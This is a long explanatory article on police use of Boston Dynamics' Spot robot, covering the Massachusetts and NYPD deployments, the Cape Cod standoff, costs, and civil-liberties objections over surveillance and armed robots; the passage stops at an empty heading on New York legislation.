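# Police use of Boston Dynamics' Spot robot and the civil-liberties dispute over it

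## Spot's first police users: Massachusetts in 2019, New York from 2020 to 2023

Spot is a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, a company in Waltham, Massachusetts. It is about the size of a German shepherd and weighs about 75 pounds. It carries cameras, and with an optional arm it can open doors. Most of its owners are industrial companies, which use it to inspect sites and equipment. Police bomb squads and tactical teams use it too, mainly to look into places where an armed person or an explosive might be.

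Few police forces used Spot at first. In April 2021, a Boston Dynamics executive said four police departments were among the users of some 500 Spots (The New York Times, *N.Y.P.D. Robot Dog's Run Is Cut Short After Fierce Backlash*, 2021). By November 2025, according to the company, more than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot, and roughly 2,000 Spots were in use worldwide (Kelly, *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, 2025).

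The public dispute over police use of Spot began in Massachusetts and New York. The Massachusetts State Police borrowed one in 2019, becoming the first police force in the country to use it, and civil-liberties advocates obtained some of the paperwork. The New York Police Department (NYPD) leased one in 2020, gave it up in April 2021 after an outcry, and bought two in 2023. Critics objected to the surveillance, the cost, the lack of public rules, and the chance that someone would arm the robots. The police answered that a robot can go through a door in place of an officer. Police had long used other robots, and the NYPD dates its own to the 1970s. But reporters covering Spot repeatedly cited a 2016 case in which Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives they had put on a bomb-disposal robot.

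### What Spot does and who steers it

The NYPD calls its Spots "Digidog". *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), the department's written rules for tactical robots, describes Digidog as about two feet tall and four feet long, with a top speed of 3.5 miles per hour and separate modes for walking, crawling, quick-stepping and climbing stairs. The NYPD's tactical robots have wide-angle, zoom and thermal cameras, lights, and two-way audio that lets an officer outside talk with someone near the robot. Officers can add gas or radiation sensors. The arm ends in a gripper, and the operator directs each of its movements while watching live video.

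The operator holds a tablet that looks like a video game controller. The robot sends its video to the tablet, and Kelly reported that in a tense situation other officers can watch the same feed on larger screens nearby. NYPD rules require the operator to stay at the scene and keep control of the robot throughout.

A person tells Spot where to go, and the robot's software handles walking and balance, according to *Robotic dogs have been put to work* (2019), a Washington Post story republished by The Nation Thailand. Industrial customers also have Spot run inspections autonomously, and Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor who specializes in robotics, told Kelly that an owner can teach it missions that need no remote operator.

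New York's robot had a human operator, but Criminal Legal News' *NYPD Forced to Put Down "Digidog" Robot* wrongly reported that it used artificial intelligence "rather than a remote human operator" to find its way around crime scenes. The error may stem from the robot's television debut in December 2020, in ABC7 New York's *A look at the NYPD's new robot dog*. In that report, Deepu John of the NYPD's technical unit said the robot used "its artificial intelligence" to get through complex environments. John, one of the officers trained to drive it, also compared the job to playing a video game.

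### The Massachusetts loan

The Massachusetts trial seems to have started through a friendship between a member of the state police dog unit and the safety officer at Boston Dynamics. Gizmodo's *U.S. Police Already Using 'Spot' Robot From Boston Dynamics* quoted an email of September 1, 2018, in which the unit member told Lieutenant Robert Schumaker that the friend had suggested to the company's developers that they show Spot to police and get their feedback. By April 2019 Marc Raibert, the company's founder and its chief executive at the time, had told a conference that the state police were using the robots and played video of Spot opening doors in a police demonstration.

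The troopers were keen on Spot. In May, some of them shared a YouTube video of it dancing to Bruno Mars. In June, a lieutenant on the special tactical operations team sent a colleague a newspaper article about the robot's upcoming sale and wrote, "Dude, it's time", according to WBUR's *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics' Spot The Robot Dog*.

Outsiders got their first hint from a Facebook post in which the state police announced a July 30, 2019 event about robotics in law enforcement. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts noticed the post and sent the state police a public records request on August 7. The loan of Spot began the same day, presumably by coincidence, since the request doesn't mention Spot and lists Boston Dynamics only as the last of four robot companies.

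The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Public records request related to the use of robotics* (2019) covered nine categories of records dating back to January 1, 2015. Kade Crockford, who directs the group's technology program, signed it. Several categories were routine, covering correspondence with vendors, internal emails, purchase orders and contracts, and training materials. Three concerned issues the group would later complain about. The fifth covered manuals, policies and procedures "governing the use or monitoring" of robots. The sixth covered any document about weaponization, defined as fitting a robot with a weapon or using it as one. The ninth covered records of any public debate, such as meeting minutes or communications with elected officials.

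Boston Dynamics lent Spot to the Massachusetts State Police bomb squad from August 7 to November 5, 2019, under a memorandum with the state police. News reports variously call the arrangement a loan or a lease. Gizmodo wrote, based on Raibert's talk, that the police had been using Spot "since at least April", but the 90-day loan started in August, so the earlier footage must come from demonstrations or tests before it.

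Its stated purpose was to evaluate what Spot could do for law enforcement, particularly the "remote inspection of potentially dangerous environments" that might hold suspects or ordnance, according to records quoted by The Nation Thailand. David Procopio, the state police spokesman, described Spot to WBUR as a "mobile remote observation device", like the department's other robots. As of 2017, the bomb squad had 18 robots worth $1.8 million, most of them on tracks, and used them weekly. Boston Dynamics lets customers write their own software for Spot, but the state police told WBUR that they had not done so and had never weaponized any robot.

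Under the memorandum, the state police could not post photographs of the borrowed robot and were not supposed to take any, though Boston Dynamics had already shown a conference audience its own video of Spot with the police. The company's standard terms also barred any use that would harm or intimidate people.

Besides testing Spot, the Massachusetts State Police used it in two live incidents. In November 2019 they confirmed the number but refused to give details, and the released documents did not include them.

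WBUR broke the story on November 25, 2019, using records the ACLU had obtained. The ACLU of Massachusetts lists these on its website as seven files. The largest contains redacted emails from 2015 to 2019. The others are an agreement between the bomb squad and the state's Department of Fire Services, a 2018 proposal to buy a small robot from another maker, and four sets of fiscal records for other vendors, including a diving company. No file title includes Boston Dynamics, so the loan terms were presumably in the emails. No title mentions weaponization either. The state police sent no written response with the files.

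No written policy turned up on when and how troopers may send in a robot, though one may have existed. When WBUR asked the state police whether they had one, they didn't say. Crockford called for both a policy and state legislation.

In April 2021 the journalist Todd Feathers asked the state police for their Spot policies and for every report on a Spot deployment since the start of 2019. He filed the request through MuckRock, a website that sends records requests and publishes the replies. After many reminders, a state police lawyer sent some reports with a covering letter, which is included in *MSP Digidog reports* (Feathers, 2021). Two of the reports had numbers beginning with 2019. One concerned a scene where the tactical team had been at work and a person died by suicide. The lawyer blacked out the person's name and address, the team's size and its tactics. In the other report, the lawyer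 removed the description of an environment in which Spot might not work well. These may be the two live incidents of the loan, or one of them may be a test; it is unclear from the letter. The lawyer restated only Feathers's request for reports and did not mention a policy.

When the loan became public, Boston Dynamics told Gizmodo that the Massachusetts State Police were its only public-safety customer so far. John Ragosa of the force's bomb squad told Kelly that the force bought a Spot in 2020 and a second in 2022, paying about $250,000 for each with add-ons, mostly with state grants.

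### New York leases a robot and gives it back

The NYPD leased its first Spot in August 2020, under a contract worth roughly $94,000 that was due to run until August 2021. The Technical Assistance Response Unit, which supplies the department's specialist equipment, ran the trial. Hardly anyone outside the police noticed at first. In October, officers took the robot to Brooklyn, where a shooting suspect had barricaded himself in a home. They later used it at a house in Queens where two armed men were holding five hostages. In December, the department showed the robot, nicknamed Digidog, to a local television station, and the unit's commander, Inspector Frank Digiacomo, promised that it would save lives.

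The dispute in New York began on February 23, 2021, when police investigating a home invasion in the Wakefield neighborhood of the Bronx sent the robot into an apartment to find out whether anyone was still inside. A police spokeswoman said nobody was, according to FOX 5 NY's *NYPD tests robot dog to clear crime scene in the Bronx*. A video of the robot on the street spread quickly. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who represents part of the Bronx in Congress, called it a "robotic surveillance ground drone" and asked when neighborhoods like that one had last seen such advanced technology for their schools or health care, according to WBGO's *'Creepy' Robot Dog Loses Job With New York Police Department*. Snopes' *Does the NYPD Use Robot Dogs in Its Police Work?* reproduces the NYPD's reply on Twitter, posted two days after the call, which said the department had used robots since the 1970s and was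 testing this model against the others it owned. In March, Ben Kallos, a city councilman from Manhattan, introduced a bill to ban the police from using weaponized robots, but it would not have applied to Digidog, which was unarmed.

The second video, which people were sharing online around April 12, did more damage. It showed Digidog at a public housing building in Manhattan, where officers had brought it to a domestic dispute that possibly involved a firearm. The police said the robot played no active part in the operation, according to Gizmodo's *NYPD was forced to abandon 'digidog'*, but many viewers objected to its being there at all. Critics saw its presence as an example of how aggressively the police treat poor communities.

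Later accounts often combine these two episodes. Criminal Legal News places the February home invasion in public housing, and Smithsonian Magazine says the police sent the robot into a public housing building during a hostage situation. The New York Times, which reported at the time and interviewed the police, describes separate deployments to a home invasion in the Bronx in February and to public housing in Manhattan in April. Reports on both videos also use the word "patrolling" loosely. According to the police, Digidog searched one apartment in the Bronx and did little in Manhattan.

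Mayor Bill de Blasio then urged the NYPD to "rethink" the robot, Fox News reported. The City Council wanted to know what it had cost, and Kallos and the Council's speaker, Corey Johnson, subpoenaed the records. The Times reported that police officials, in response to the subpoena, disclosed that the department had ended the contract on April 22, 2021, four months early. Fox News, relying on the Times report, later wrote that the police dropped the lease in response to the Council's inquiries, but the Times did not report whether the subpoena helped end it.

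John Miller, the deputy commissioner for intelligence and counterterrorism, confirmed the cancellation on April 28 and explained it to The New York Times. He said the police had planned to keep testing the robot until August, but it had become a "target" for people who improperly used it to fuel arguments about race and surveillance, and who had found "the catchphrases and the language to somehow make this evil". He said the police had deployed it about half a dozen times, and he did not rule out using Digidog again.

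Miller had blamed politics and bad information for the loss of a useful tool, but the mayor's office gave a different explanation for the decision. Bill Neidhardt, de Blasio's spokesman, said he was "glad the Digidog was put down," called the robot creepy and alienating, and said it sent New Yorkers the wrong message.

The Council got an answer about the contract, but reporters had less success getting records than the ACLU had in Massachusetts. Feathers (2021), in *NYPD Digidog reports*, asked on April 13 for the department's Digidog policies and deployment reports. Two days later, Offenhartz (2021), in *Boston Dynamics*, asked for its contracts and communications with Boston Dynamics. The NYPD promised both replies for late August 2021, then postponed them to June 24, 2022, citing staff shortages and a backlog. MuckRock lists no released files for either request.

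### The return in April 2023

De Blasio's successor, Eric Adams, was a former police officer and liked the robot. On April 11, 2023, he announced in Times Square that "Digidog is out of the pound". He said the city had stepped back after a few loud people opposed the robot, and that he did not operate that way (Matthews, 2023, *Eric Adams hails arrival of robot police dog*). Along with Digidog, which was a purchase, he presented two pilot projects: a wheeled security robot for the Times Square subway station and a launcher that sticks a GPS tracker on a fleeing car.

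The city had bought two of the robots for about $750,000, according to StateScoop's *NYPD introduces two robot policing technologies, GPS dart system* (2023). The money came from asset forfeiture, meaning property that authorities seize in connection with crimes, typically drug cases. Digiacomo, whose unit was to run the robots, gave the same price and funding source at the press conference. The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD POST Act Compliance Failures* (2023), a complaint letter to the department's inspector general, cites the mayor's official transcript of his remarks, and Amsterdam News also attributes the figure to him.

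ABC7 New York's *Mayor Adams and NYPD roll out high-tech crimefighting tools in Times Square* (2023) gave a much lower price for Digidog, $74,000, as did Morris (2021) in *Bad dog! NYPD kennels its robotic K9 after backlash*. New York paid $750,000 for two robots, or about $375,000 each, five times as much. No official explained the difference publicly, as far as the press coverage shows. Add-ons probably account for a good part of it, since the Massachusetts State Police also paid far more than the base price, though about a third less per robot than New York. The $94,000 figure applies only to the 2020 lease.

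Adams described using the two robots in cases involving barricaded suspects and armed people inside buildings: "instead of sending police in there, you send Digidog in there". Deployments were to begin that summer. Chief of Department Jeffrey Maddrey, the NYPD's highest-ranking uniformed officer, listed hostage negotiations, counterterrorism incidents and "other situations as needed". StateScoop reported that he also mentioned bomb threats. Maddrey said the robots might encounter crime suspects and people in a mental health crisis, and would be deployed only on his order. Police Commissioner Keechant Sewell said that Digidog would not use facial recognition, and the department told Newsday that the robots were unarmed. Each had gauges for radiation, gas and heat.

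The city kept the robots this time, despite immediate objections. In a joint statement, four City Council members declared their "categorical opposition" and recalled that New Yorkers had defeated the project once before.

Within a few days or so, Digidog got credit for a rescue operation that probably used a different robot. A parking garage collapsed in Manhattan that month, a robot dog went in to survey the wreckage, and Adams told reporters that this was why he had got the dog. Amsterdam News reported it as Digidog's first job. But the city's fire department had acquired two Spots in 2022, as Smithsonian Magazine noted, and the robot in the garage reportedly had a Dalmatian paint pattern, which suggests it belonged to the fire department.

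On the day of the Times Square announcement, the NYPD added Digidog to its existing published policy on "situational awareness cameras". That policy leaves deployment decisions to the specialist units at the scene and does not mention the chief's personal order. Digidog's separate policy, which also covers two tracked robots, dates from February 4, 2026, after the City Council amended the city's surveillance disclosure law.

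## The police case: keeping people out of danger

Police who use Spot defend it mainly by arguing that it can inspect a dangerous scene before an officer does. When an armed man has shut himself in a house, or a suitcase may hold a bomb, an officer who goes to look may die or may kill someone. Keith Taylor, a former SWAT (tactical team) sergeant in the NYPD who teaches at John Jay College of Criminal Justice, told The New York Times that Spot helps police learn what they need "without having a deadly firefight", according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Is Selling its 70-Pound Robot Dog To Police Departments*.

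The argument for the robot is strongest when it counts the suspect's safety too. An officer who opens a bedroom door and meets a man with a rifle has perhaps a second to decide whether to shoot. An operator watching a screen outside is in much less danger, so he can wait and talk to the man through the robot's speaker. Neighbors and relatives are also safer if nobody starts shooting. Tim McGuirk, a spokesman for the Massachusetts State Police, told Police Magazine that Spot "helps first responders achieve a peaceful outcome without injury".

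SWAT teams may also need robots more than they used to. In a 2022 paper, the National Tactical Officers Association, their professional body, opposed many uses of no-knock warrants, which let police enter a home without announcing themselves. In *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, a report on four-legged robots from CJTTEC, a US center that evaluates police technology, analysts thought this might keep increasing demand for robots. This is indirect support at most, because the association's paper was about warrants, and a team that gives up surprise can also wait and negotiate instead of sending in a robot.

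Bomb squads have had robots since the 1980s, so the case for Spot in particular is that it can both climb stairs and open doors. In *Your partner in public safety*, a 2024 Boston Dynamics webinar for police customers, Lieutenant Francis Rego, a commander of the Miami-Dade police SWAT team, said that older robots with arms have trouble on stairs and that many robots that can climb have no arm to open a door. Spot climbs stairs when the operator pushes the joystick forward. To open a door, the operator selects "open door" on the tablet, points to the knob in the video and answers a few questions. The software then turns the knob and, if the door has a spring, holds it open with one of the robot's feet. Boston Dynamics says this can take as little as 15 seconds. Police in Portland, Oregon, expect to use their Spot on stairs, airplanes, mass transit and disaster sites, where tracked robots can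 have trouble, according to KYKN's *Portland Police Agencies Introduce Advanced 4-Legged Robot* (2025).

### The Cape Cod standoff

The incident that police and the company cite most took place in Barnstable, on Cape Cod, on March 6, 2024. A man had fired a rifle at officers and barricaded himself in a house. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he was also accused of holding his mother at knifepoint, but that police got her and other relatives out. Kelly described the robot's job as a "hostage-rescue mission", although police seem to have rescued the relatives before sending the robot in.

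Three bomb squad troopers arrived at noon to help the local SWAT team. The Massachusetts State Police's *MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (2024) gives the fullest account of what followed. The troopers deployed two tracked robots called PackBots and a Spot nicknamed Roscoe. Trooper John Ragosa steered Spot through the two upper floors, found nobody, and took it down to the basement. He had checked a closet and was about to open another door when the man came out of a bedroom with the rifle.

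The man knocked the robot over and started up the stairs, not knowing that Spot can get back on its feet. Ragosa stood it up and walked it up the stairs after him. The man noticed it behind him, knocked it down again and raised the rifle, and Ragosa lost contact with the robot. The troopers later found that the man had shot it three times. The man then fired at a PackBot outside a sliding door, missed, and hit an above-ground pool in the backyard. SWAT officers put tear gas into the house, and the man surrendered soon after.

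Boston Dynamics said it was "relieved that the only casualty that day was our robot," according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024). The company called the standoff a great example of how such robots can save lives. It gave the troopers a new Spot and put the damaged one in the museum at its headquarters. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, concluded that the robot took the bullets in place of a trooper.

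That last claim assumes that a trooper would otherwise have been on those stairs. The state police were more careful, writing that Spot removed the need to send in people or a real dog "at that stage of response" and "may have prevented" an exchange of gunfire. This seems about right, since Spot searched two floors and part of a basement with an armed man in the house, and no officer had to do it. But once the relatives were out, police could have stayed outside and used tear gas, which is how the standoff ended. Knowing where the man was presumably helped them use it. The robots also drew fire, and at least one bullet ended up outdoors, where it hit a pool but could have hit a neighbor.

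### Other deployments

Most of the other well-known cases are weaker evidence that Spot keeps people out of danger. In St. Petersburg, Florida, in 2022, police sent Spot up to a man who had crashed a car while trying to kidnap his son, so that they could watch him and see whether he was armed. In 2024, the Massachusetts State Police used a Spot to assess a chemical accident at a middle school in North Andover. Kelly reported each case in about a sentence and didn't say what the robot found. According to Gizmodo, New York's police used their Spot in the field six times before giving it up, but those included the empty apartment in the Bronx and the Manhattan call where the robot played no active part.

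Los Angeles police must report every use of their Spot, a condition the City Council set when it accepted the robot as a donation in 2023. The reports cover at least eight deployments between August 2023 and June 2025.

In two early LAPD deployments, the robot protected the suspect as well as officers. In August 2023, while officers negotiated with a man in a standoff, the operator used the robot's arm to drag a rifle away from him. In November, officers put the robot between a man on a bus and his gun, and he surrendered. In October, officers used the robot only to watch from a hallway during negotiations, and the standoff ended after police used chemical agents, according to NBC Los Angeles' *LAPD reports 2 more uses of its robotic dog*. A fourth use followed in Van Nuys in late January 2024, according to KNX News' *When is the LAPD robot dog deployed?*

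The next four are in the LAPD's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025):

- In September 2024, officers searched a property for further suspects after a police shooting. The robot checked the overgrown yard and several rooms, but a camera on its gripper failed and it couldn't open an inner door. A police dog team went in, and nobody was there.
- In December, a man wanted for an assault with a sword had apparently climbed into a neighbor's apartment. The robot's thermal camera picked up a possible heat source under a pile in a closet. The man came out during the search and officers arrested him.
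- In February 2025, officers used the robot to find out whether an armed man was in a shed. He talked with them and came out holding a pistol, which the operator saw on the video. He ran off, and police caught him later.
- In March, a man who had pointed a rifle at pedestrians was already in custody when the robot went into the building. It checked the route for the officers who searched it.

The December and February cases support the police argument well. The other two support it less, because no suspect was inside, although officers could not have been sure of that beforehand. In those two cases, a police shooting had also happened before the robot went in. Spot arrives with a specialist team after someone has approved its use, so it can do little about encounters that turn violent in the first few minutes.

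Rego's main argument for Spot was its speed. In one Miami-Dade case, the robot searched an apartment in less than six minutes and found a man who had killed two people and then himself. Rego said older robots could take 30 minutes to an hour to clear a house. The real difference is probably smaller, since he was comparing an apartment with a house. Still, a faster search means officers spend less time standing on the perimeter in heavy vests in the Florida sun.

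Some police forces use Spot far more than others. Houston's police, who have three, had used Spot more than 250 times, according to Kamila Blain, who sells the robots to public safety agencies for Boston Dynamics. She gave the figure to the student newspaper FHS Post and did not define a "use". Honolulu's police had not used theirs since 2021, Civil Beat (2025) found. A spokeswoman said programmers were looking into what it might do in future.

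### When the robot failed

Spot had several problems in its first police trial, despite the troopers' enthusiasm. Statt describes the trial in *Boston Dynamics' Spot isn't quite the terrifying robot hunter*, using 28 pages of Massachusetts State Police emails that the online magazine OneZero had obtained. During a live threat in 2019, the bomb squad told Spot to approach a suspicious briefcase, but it went into "sit" mode. At other times it had trouble with tall grass or fell over "for no apparent reason". Gizmodo, citing the same emails, reported that it once toppled after a "front leg panic" and paced in place on a steep slope.

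The police called these problems "initial hiccups", and Spot did eventually get video of the briefcase, though the picture was poor. Boston Dynamics said the squad had been doing early testing. Both points are reasonable, and Spot has had years of software updates since, but a bomb technician needs a robot that works the first time. Outsiders also can't easily check which weaknesses remain. The lawyer who redacted the state police reports for Feathers argued that naming the environment where Spot may have difficulty would jeopardize emergency preparedness. That concern is understandable, since a suspect could use the information.

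In Miami-Dade, a retired police lieutenant barricaded herself in a house, fired four times at the SWAT team, and then poured laundry detergent over the living room floor. Spot kept slipping until the team had to pull it out. Rego, who had seen the trick once before, acknowledged the failure but said Boston Dynamics then wrote a software update for slick floors. He considers this an advantage over older robots, which did not improve after delivery.

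### Are legs worth the price?

Spot has spread despite these problems. Fortune (2021) reported that police departments were using only four of the robots in April 2021. By November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams had them. Brendan Schulman, the company's vice president of policy, told Kelly that police interest had surged in the previous two years. The robot starts at around $100,000, but police usually pay much more because they add the arm, better cameras and better radios. The standard Wi-Fi link works well in a factory but poorly through the walls of a large building. Prices still vary a lot. In the most recent report, the Seattle police bomb squad bought a Spot for $360,000 (TechSpot, 2026).

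| Police force | Year | Price per robot | Who paid | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | By 2021 | $150,000 | Federal pandemic aid | Civil Beat |
| Massachusetts State Police | 2020, 2022 | About $250,000 | Mostly state grants | Kelly |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | $278,000 | Donation | KNX News |
| Portland, Oregon | 2024 | About $150,000 | Federal grant | KYKN |
| Wichita, Kansas (two) | 2026 | About $325,000 | Not stated | DroneXL |
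| Seattle | 2026 | $360,000 | Federal grant and city money | TechSpot |

Robin Murphy, an emeritus professor of computer science and engineering at Texas A&M University, asked Kelly whether the extra mobility of a legged robot is worth the cost and complexity. She also said not every department is equipped to own one. The Massachusetts bomb squad's 18 older robots were worth an average of about $100,000 each in 2017, so a Spot costs the force roughly two and a half times as much. Immigration and Customs Enforcement recently spent around $78,000 on a robot from the Canadian company Icor that, according to Kelly, can do similar tasks.

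Legs seem to matter for some jobs. Los Angeles officers chose Spot because of an overgrown yard, rough ground around a shed, and clothes and debris that would have obstructed a robot's tracks. Branches near the shed would also have blocked a drone. These judgments are plausible, but they came from the team asking to use the robot, and nobody tried a tracked robot first. Watching a hallway probably didn't require legs.

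Drones are the other alternative, and a cheaper robot plus a drone might do much of this work. Ragosa prefers Spot because, in his experience, its battery lasts about an hour and a half, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a drone. Miami-Dade uses a drone to watch for anyone coming up behind while Spot opens a door.

Spot's value depends heavily on how often a force needs it. Eight uses of a $278,000 robot in Los Angeles come to about $35,000 each, before training and repairs, which is cheap if one of them prevented a death. These police and company accounts show that Spot can search a dangerous room. They don't show how many deaths or injuries it prevents, because none of them compares standoffs that involved Spot with similar ones that didn't. A standoff that ends peacefully with a robot inside might have ended peacefully without one. The accounts are also mostly stories that users and the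 manufacturer chose to tell.

Police forces also have little reason to work this out when someone else is paying. Blain said in the webinar that departments usually can't buy Spot from their ordinary budgets and have to find grants, and that Boston Dynamics had hired a company to give them free help finding them.

### Seattle's purchase

Seattle police announced their first Spot, for the arson and bomb squad, in November 2026. The squad already had five robots on treads, some nearly 20 years old, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). Spot weighs less than 100 pounds and fits in an ordinary pickup truck, so technicians can get it to a scene sooner. An operator up to about a mile away can send it through a door to lift a suspected bomb into a safe container.

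The most detailed account of the funding is *Seattle Police's $360K Robot Dog Raises Questions About Spending and Surveillance* (2026), an unsigned article in The Seattle Focal, a small local site. The robot was part of a $1.2 million purchase that also included an $824,000 patrol boat. A federal port security grant covered three quarters of the total, and the city paid about $304,000. The City Council unanimously approved the grant money on April 14 as part of a larger package, without discussing the robot.

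Seattle requires a privacy review before the city acquires such technology. According to TechSpot, the police said the council's approval came after the review, but the Seattle Focal reported that the city's technology department finished the review three days after the vote. Both versions may come from one loosely worded police statement. KIRO 7's paraphrase could mean that the review came before the purchase but not before the vote, which would satisfy the rule.

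Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) lists a Spot review among those from April to June, without an exact date. Reviewers found that the robot collects personally identifiable data but needed no new surveillance report because an existing one covered it. The entry describes an "additional" Spot, so it may concern the second robot that the police are planning to buy rather than the first.

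The case for a second Spot is hard to assess because the police have not disclosed how often they have used the first or why they need another. They wrote that the robot fills "critical gaps" in detecting dangerous objects and preventing terrorism, but they didn't name the gaps or say whether any of the five older robots had ever failed. The Seattle Focal reported that Seattle had 53 reports of explosions and bomb threats through October 2026, down from 73 in the same months of 2025, and that neither of the two "critical" bomb threats the squad answered in 2026 involved an explosive. Low numbers alone don't make the robot a waste, because a bomb squad has to prepare for rare events.

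## The civil-liberties case: public rules, privacy and force

Critics of police robots may accept sending one toward a bomb or a gunman. Pusic and Garon (2024), in *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing*, a University of Michigan memo that calls for tighter oversight, allow that Spot may serve a unique purpose in such emergencies. Critics complain instead that the police don't disclose their rules for using the robot, that it is a moving camera, that someone will eventually arm it, that New York tried it out in poor neighborhoods, and that people call it a dog. News reports tend to lump these complaints together, although the police have a good answer to some of them and almost none to others.

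### Rules nobody can read

In 2019, Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts objected that outsiders could not tell whether the state police were misusing Spot, though Crockford did not accuse them of doing so. Even with the released records, Crockford told WBUR, "We just really don't know enough" about how the police were using the robot. Without a published use policy, residents have no rules by which to judge a particular deployment.

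Crockford also called the company's terms of service "just insufficient" and wanted a state law to set minimum protections. The terms are a contract between the police and the manufacturer, so someone whose home the robot enters usually can't enforce them.

Thor Eells, a former SWAT commander who was then executive director of the National Tactical Officers Association, agreed that people need more information about these robots, but he thought police could provide it while keeping some tactics secret. That seems right, because a department can publish who may authorize a robot and what the robot must never do, and still not tell a gunman which door it will use.

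### A camera that walks

Crockford also worried about what police could attach to Spot, and described the possible surveillance uses as "almost limitless". New York bought two of the robots in 2023. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) lists the equipment police bought with them, including thermal cameras, a gas detector, sensitive microphones and a laser scanner that builds a 3D model of a room. The arm has its own camera, which the operator can point at things a fixed camera would miss.

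Eells replied that the Constitution still applies. He told WBUR that police who need a warrant to enter a house also need one to send in a robot, and that they normally use robots for barricades and hostage situations, not routine surveillance. That addresses entry into homes, but not how long police may keep a 3D scan of somebody's bedroom, or what the robot may record in a street or lobby, where officers often need no warrant. Courts can also be slow to address new tools. The Supreme Court did not rule on attaching GPS trackers to suspects' cars until 2012, when it required a warrant.

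The record so far supports Eells on how police use the robot. The NYPD told the city's inspector general that it had deployed Digidog three times in 2021 and once in 2023. The inspector general's staff attributed the 2023 search of the collapsed parking garage to the fire department. The NYPD's count is hard to reconcile with Miller's "half a dozen" deployments by April 2021, and it omits the Brooklyn standoff of October 2020. But by either count, nobody was using the robot to patrol New York.

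### Dallas and the fear of armed robots

In 2016 a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers. Police put explosives on a bomb-disposal robot, sent it to where he was and detonated them, killing him. Experts told WBUR that this was the first time anyone had intentionally killed a person with a non-military robot. The ACLU of Florida describes the robot as wheeled. It was not a Spot, which Boston Dynamics had not yet put on sale.

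The case matters to the dispute over Spot because the Dallas police improvised, arming a robot that had not been sold to them as a weapon. The Massachusetts State Police said that they had never weaponized any of their robots, but that statement was only about the past, and the Dallas police could have said the same the day before. Any robot that can carry a camera to a suspect could probably also carry a small explosive.

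Dallas also complicates the critics' case, because the man had already killed five people and more officers might have died trying to reach him. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, argued similarly in November 2022, when the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots with explosive charges if lives were at stake. Only a few senior officers could have authorized such use. After a public outcry, the city reversed itself within about a week and banned deadly force by robot.

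The one killing in Dallas in 2016 can't show whether police would reserve such a weapon for similar cases. Critics can point out that the present restraint depends heavily on manufacturers. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) named Skydio, which supplies drones to many police forces, among the companies with contractual limits similar to those of Boston Dynamics. Five years later, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Skydio's chief executive said the company had been wrong to suggest that it would stop the military from arming its drones. He was talking about military rather than police use, but his statement shows how easily a company can drop a promise of this kind.

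The EFF wants a legal ban on armed police robots that also covers pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers, which San Francisco's ban on deadly force by robots leaves out. Human Rights Watch goes further and links police robots to its campaign against weapons that choose their own targets. Those weapons raise a separate problem from the Dallas case, where people chose the target and set off the bomb.

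### Public housing and the police budget

The 2021 protests in New York were about where the police took Digidog and what else the city could have spent the money on. Human Rights Watch quoted Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's objection to deploying it "for testing on low-income communities of color with under-resourced schools". In Scientific American's *The NYPD’s Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* (2021), David Gunkel, a professor of communication at Northern Illinois University, said that police entering public housing already have far more power than the residents, and that bringing an imposing machine makes the imbalance worse. The timing added to the opposition, because many Americans were then questioning police budgets and the treatment of minorities. Gunkel thought people would have reacted very differently if they had first seen the robot rescue someone from a fire.

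John Miller of the NYPD accused critics of misusing the robot to argue about race and surveillance. He had a point about some of the details, since "surveillance drone" is a poor description of a robot that a nearby officer steered through one empty apartment. But Ocasio-Cortez was mainly complaining about priorities, and a more accurate description would not have answered her. Race is also a legitimate subject in an argument about policing.

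The evidence that the NYPD singled out poor neighborhoods is weak. The known calls involved barricades, hostages or reported violence, so the police did not simply pick the addresses, and there were too few calls to show a pattern. New York's disclosure law doesn't help much to settle the question, because it requires the police to discuss whether their written policy could affect some groups more than others, but not whether the technology could. The inspector general has asked the department to discuss the technology's effects instead.

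Miller said Digidog was cheaper and more advanced than the robots the department had used before, WBGO reported. Pusic and Garon think the price alone is a strong reason for cities to buy few of these robots, because bomb scares and hostage situations are so rare. This objection was stronger in 2023, when New York bought two robots for about eight times the value of the canceled lease.

### Calling it a dog

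Beryl Lipton, a senior investigative researcher at the EFF, told Kelly that she was wary of the "affectionate framing" of Spot as a dog. "It's another piece of police technology," she said. People who find a machine endearing may ask fewer questions about what it records. Police and politicians seem to enjoy the joke, as shown by the name "Roscoe" in Massachusetts and Mayor Adams's line about the pound.

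In New York, though, the resemblance to a dog probably hurt the police. Critics compared Digidog to the robot dogs that hunt people in an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, and de Blasio's office called it creepy. Gunkel noted that the same company's robots had won sympathy a few years earlier, when videos showed engineers kicking them. People react strongly to the dog shape, but how they react depends on what they see the robot doing.

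Ryan Calo, the robotics law professor, thinks this reaction is a reason for rules. He told WBUR that Spot operates much like an older robot such as the PackBot but feels different, so police would be smart to publish a policy and let people compare it with what officers do. By 2025 he was putting it more strongly, telling Kelly that people's unease is "not just a psychological quirk" because overusing robots would make the police seem less human and damage their ties with the community. He still favored using them in situations that police had specified in writing beforehand.

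Calo may understate the difference between Spot and older robots, since Spot can climb stairs and open doors on the same trip, but his conclusion holds either way. If Spot is much like older robots, the rules should cover all of them, including the kind that Dallas used. If it can go where older robots can't, police need to say when they will send it there. Unease alone is enough to justify a few pages of published rules, though it would be a weak reason to ban a useful tool.

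### New York: a weapons bill and a disclosure law

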